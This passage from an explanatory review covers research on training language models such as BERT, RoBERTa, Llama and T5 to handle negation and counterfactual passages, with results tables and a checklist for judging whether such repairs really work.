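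Like the BLD score, these error rates include facts the model can't complete even without negation, and BERT completed only 10 to 29% of the positive statements correctly. They also count any word other than the original answer as a success. After training, BERT's top completion for "Charles Nodier did not die in ___" changed from "Paris" to "vain". Yoon's team saw a similar problem when they used unlikelihood training on Gemma, so their own method instead amplifies the model's existing response to "not".

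The benefit carried over to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but its size varied by dataset. On versions with added negation, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 74.5% for RTE, but by less than two points for SNLI and MNLI. RTE has far less training data than the other two, and Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the longer fine-tuning on SNLI and MNLI erased what BERT had learned about negation.

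The method also failed on BERT-large, whose errors didn't fall at the learning rate used for the smaller BERT. A rate ten times higher reduced them slightly, but accuracy on ConceptNet's positive statements dropped from 19.3% to 13.6%.

### Predicting whether a negation comes next

While Hosseini's program mostly added "not", Tan and Blanco trained models on 214 negation cues, of which 167 were affixal (such as "unable"), 36 were single words and 11 were longer phrases such as "no longer". The model reads one sentence from Wikipedia and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. For example, the answer is yes for "The room was extremely hot and crowded", because the next sentence says that everyone felt uncomfortable, and the "un-" in "uncomfortable" is a negation.

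The training set had about 1.7 million examples, split equally between the three types of cue. The task is hard, since a simple classifier scored only 57.7% and guessing would score 50%. It doesn't require the model to work out what a negation means, so any benefit for question answering would have to be indirect.

Tan and Blanco then fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for each benchmark, while the Llama models answered without further training. Affixal cues gave the best accuracy on CondaQA for all four models below. The scores are before and after training on those cues:

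| Test | Guessing | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA, accuracy | n/a | 46.8 → 50.1% | 54.1 → 68.0% | 48.6 → 50.1% | 58.9 → 59.6% |
| CondaQA, consistency | n/a | 2.2 → 6.7% | 12.7 → 33.4% | 2.1 → 3.3% | 14.8 → 15.3% |
| NeQA (negated questions) | 50% | 70 → 83% | 42 → 44% | 38 → 40% | 63 → 70% |
| NevIR (choosing a document) | 50% | 69.7 → 72.0% | 73.8 → 77.4% | 43.1 → 50.6% | 47.8 → 51.3% |
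| NMoNLI (the dog and the mammal) | 50% | 6 → 8% | 6 → 14% | 43.5 → 51.0% | 48.5 → 50.0% |
| ScoNe | 50% | 62.8 → 63.3% | 64.4 → 61.7% | 49.2 → 51.2% | 53.4 → 64.4% |

RoBERTa's gain on CondaQA is the most impressive, but most of it may have little to do with negation. As a control, Tan and Blanco trained the models to predict whether one sentence follows another, using text without negation. This training brought RoBERTa to 63.9% on CondaQA, which accounts for about 70% of its gain. They write that the control training made performance worse, but it did so only for the other three models. RoBERTa's original training, unlike BERT's, didn't include this task, so RoBERTa may simply have benefited from practice in relating sentences. Its consistency also rose by 15 points on paraphrases, where the meaning stays the same, compared with 19 points on changes of scope.

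On NevIR and NMoNLI, both Llama models improved only to the level of guessing. RoBERTa more than doubled its score on NMoNLI but still got 86% of the questions wrong. NeQA's test has only 100 questions, so a change of a few points could be noise.

The advantage of affixal cues is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. When Tan and Blanco used six cues of each type and the same number of examples for every cue, RoBERTa scored 66.4% on CondaQA with affixal cues, 66.1% with single words and 65.8% with phrases. Greater variety among the affixal cues may explain much of their original lead. Some of the cues came from CondaQA itself, so the results don't show whether the training helps with unfamiliar cues.

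### Separate answers from the passage and from memory

For entity substitution, training must not teach the model to accept every passage as true. Faithfulness-QA always rewards the passage's answer, but a model can also learn to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 to do this. When an altered passage said that Freddie Highmore was the first person on the Moon, the model gave Highmore as the passage's answer and Neil Armstrong as the answer from memory.

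The training data was built from Natural Questions, using Longpre's program to swap names in the passages. It also includes examples with an empty or irrelevant passage, for which the correct answer from the passage is "unanswerable". In every example, the correct answer from memory is the original Natural Questions answer.

| Training examples | Original passages | Swapped passages | "Unanswerable" for irrelevant passages |
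|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages only | 79.3% | 66.8% | n/a |
| With swapped passages | 80.7% | 79.6% | n/a |
| With empty and irrelevant passages | 80.8% | 69.3% | 27.7% |
| With all of these | 78.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |
| With all of these, giving two answers | 78.1% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

Training on swapped passages raised accuracy on new swapped passages by 13 points without lowering it on the originals. Adding the empty and irrelevant passages raised it by another five points but lowered accuracy on the originals by about two. Asking the model for a second answer made almost no difference to the first.

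Both kinds of added example were necessary to keep the two answers distinct. With only swapped passages added, the model gave the same answer twice in 92% of the swapped cases. With all the examples, this fell to 18%. In one remaining case, "Robert Remak" replaced Sigmund Freud in a passage on psychoanalysis, and the model gave Remak as both answers.

Two results suggest that the model had partly learned to detect the swaps. It was more accurate on swapped passages than on real ones, and Neeman and colleagues suggest that it might recognize altered text. Its answers from memory were also right more often with a swapped passage (44.7%) than with none (31.1%), so it was probably using the rest of the passage as a hint. Because the same program made the training and test swaps, the model could have learned to pick the name that looks out of place, as a randomly chosen name often does, and that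 would give the right answer.

The model's "memory" also consisted largely of answers from fine-tuning. Given an empty passage, it correctly answered only 7.4% of questions whose answers hadn't appeared in the training data.

Swapped passages may also be useful in small numbers. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) used them to train small T5 and Qwen2.5 models to imitate larger ones. GPT-4o-mini chose a plausible new answer and edited the passage to support it. The researchers kept an edit only if the larger model gave the new answer and depended on the passage for it. Training on 32 pairs of original and edited passages raised the T5 models' exact-match scores on TriviaQA by an average of 8.8 points compared with training without edits. This fits Joshi and He's finding that edited examples help most when there is little training data.

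### How to judge a repair

A higher score on edited questions can come from a better response to the edit, from extra training in general or from a shortcut. To tell these apart, a tester can take the following steps:

1. **Train a control model.** It should get the same amount of ordinary data, as DRAGON's developers intended when they trained RoBERTa on the books used for DRAGON's joint pretraining on text and graph. The tester should train several copies of each model.
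2. **Hold out some cues.** For example, train on "not" and "never" but test on "without" and "un-". The test should also include cues from training, so that the difference between the two is visible.
3. **Hold out some types of entity.** A model trained on swapped people can be tested on places and organizations. The correct answers shouldn't appear in the fine-tuning data.
4. **Use edits made another way.** If a program wrote the training edits, people should write at least some of the test edits.
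5. **Ask the unedited questions again.** Accuracy on them, and on unrelated tasks, shows what the repair cost.
6. **Report consistency.** A model that gains on edited questions by getting more of the originals wrong hasn't improved much.

The tester should also look for new habits, especially changing the answer whenever "not" appears. Suppose that a yes/no test has equal numbers of pairs where "not" changes the answer and where it doesn't, and that each model below gets all the originals right:

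| What the model does | Consistency where the answer should change | Consistency where it should stay the same | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "not" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always changes its answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Applies "not" correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If training replaced the first habit with the second, it would look completely successful on a test containing only answers that should change, but the overall score here would stay at 50%.

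A similar error is to call every negated statement false. In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) tested models on about 380,000 generated sentences, including "Bills are never part of birds" (false) and "Bills are never part of human bodies" (true). Without training on these sentences, Google's Flan-T5-XXL correctly judged 96% of the negated sentences in the first example's group and 6% in the second's. Fine-tuning on negated sentences improved the models' scores, but García-Ferrero and colleagues conclude that the models still didn't generalize well.

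A model trained on entity substitutions may learn to choose whichever name seems out of place. A tester can check for this by putting an unlikely name elsewhere in the passage and leaving the answer unchanged. For example, if the passage says that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon and that Freddie Highmore designed the rocket, a model that has learned to answer from what the passage states should still answer "Armstrong" when asked who was first on the Moon.
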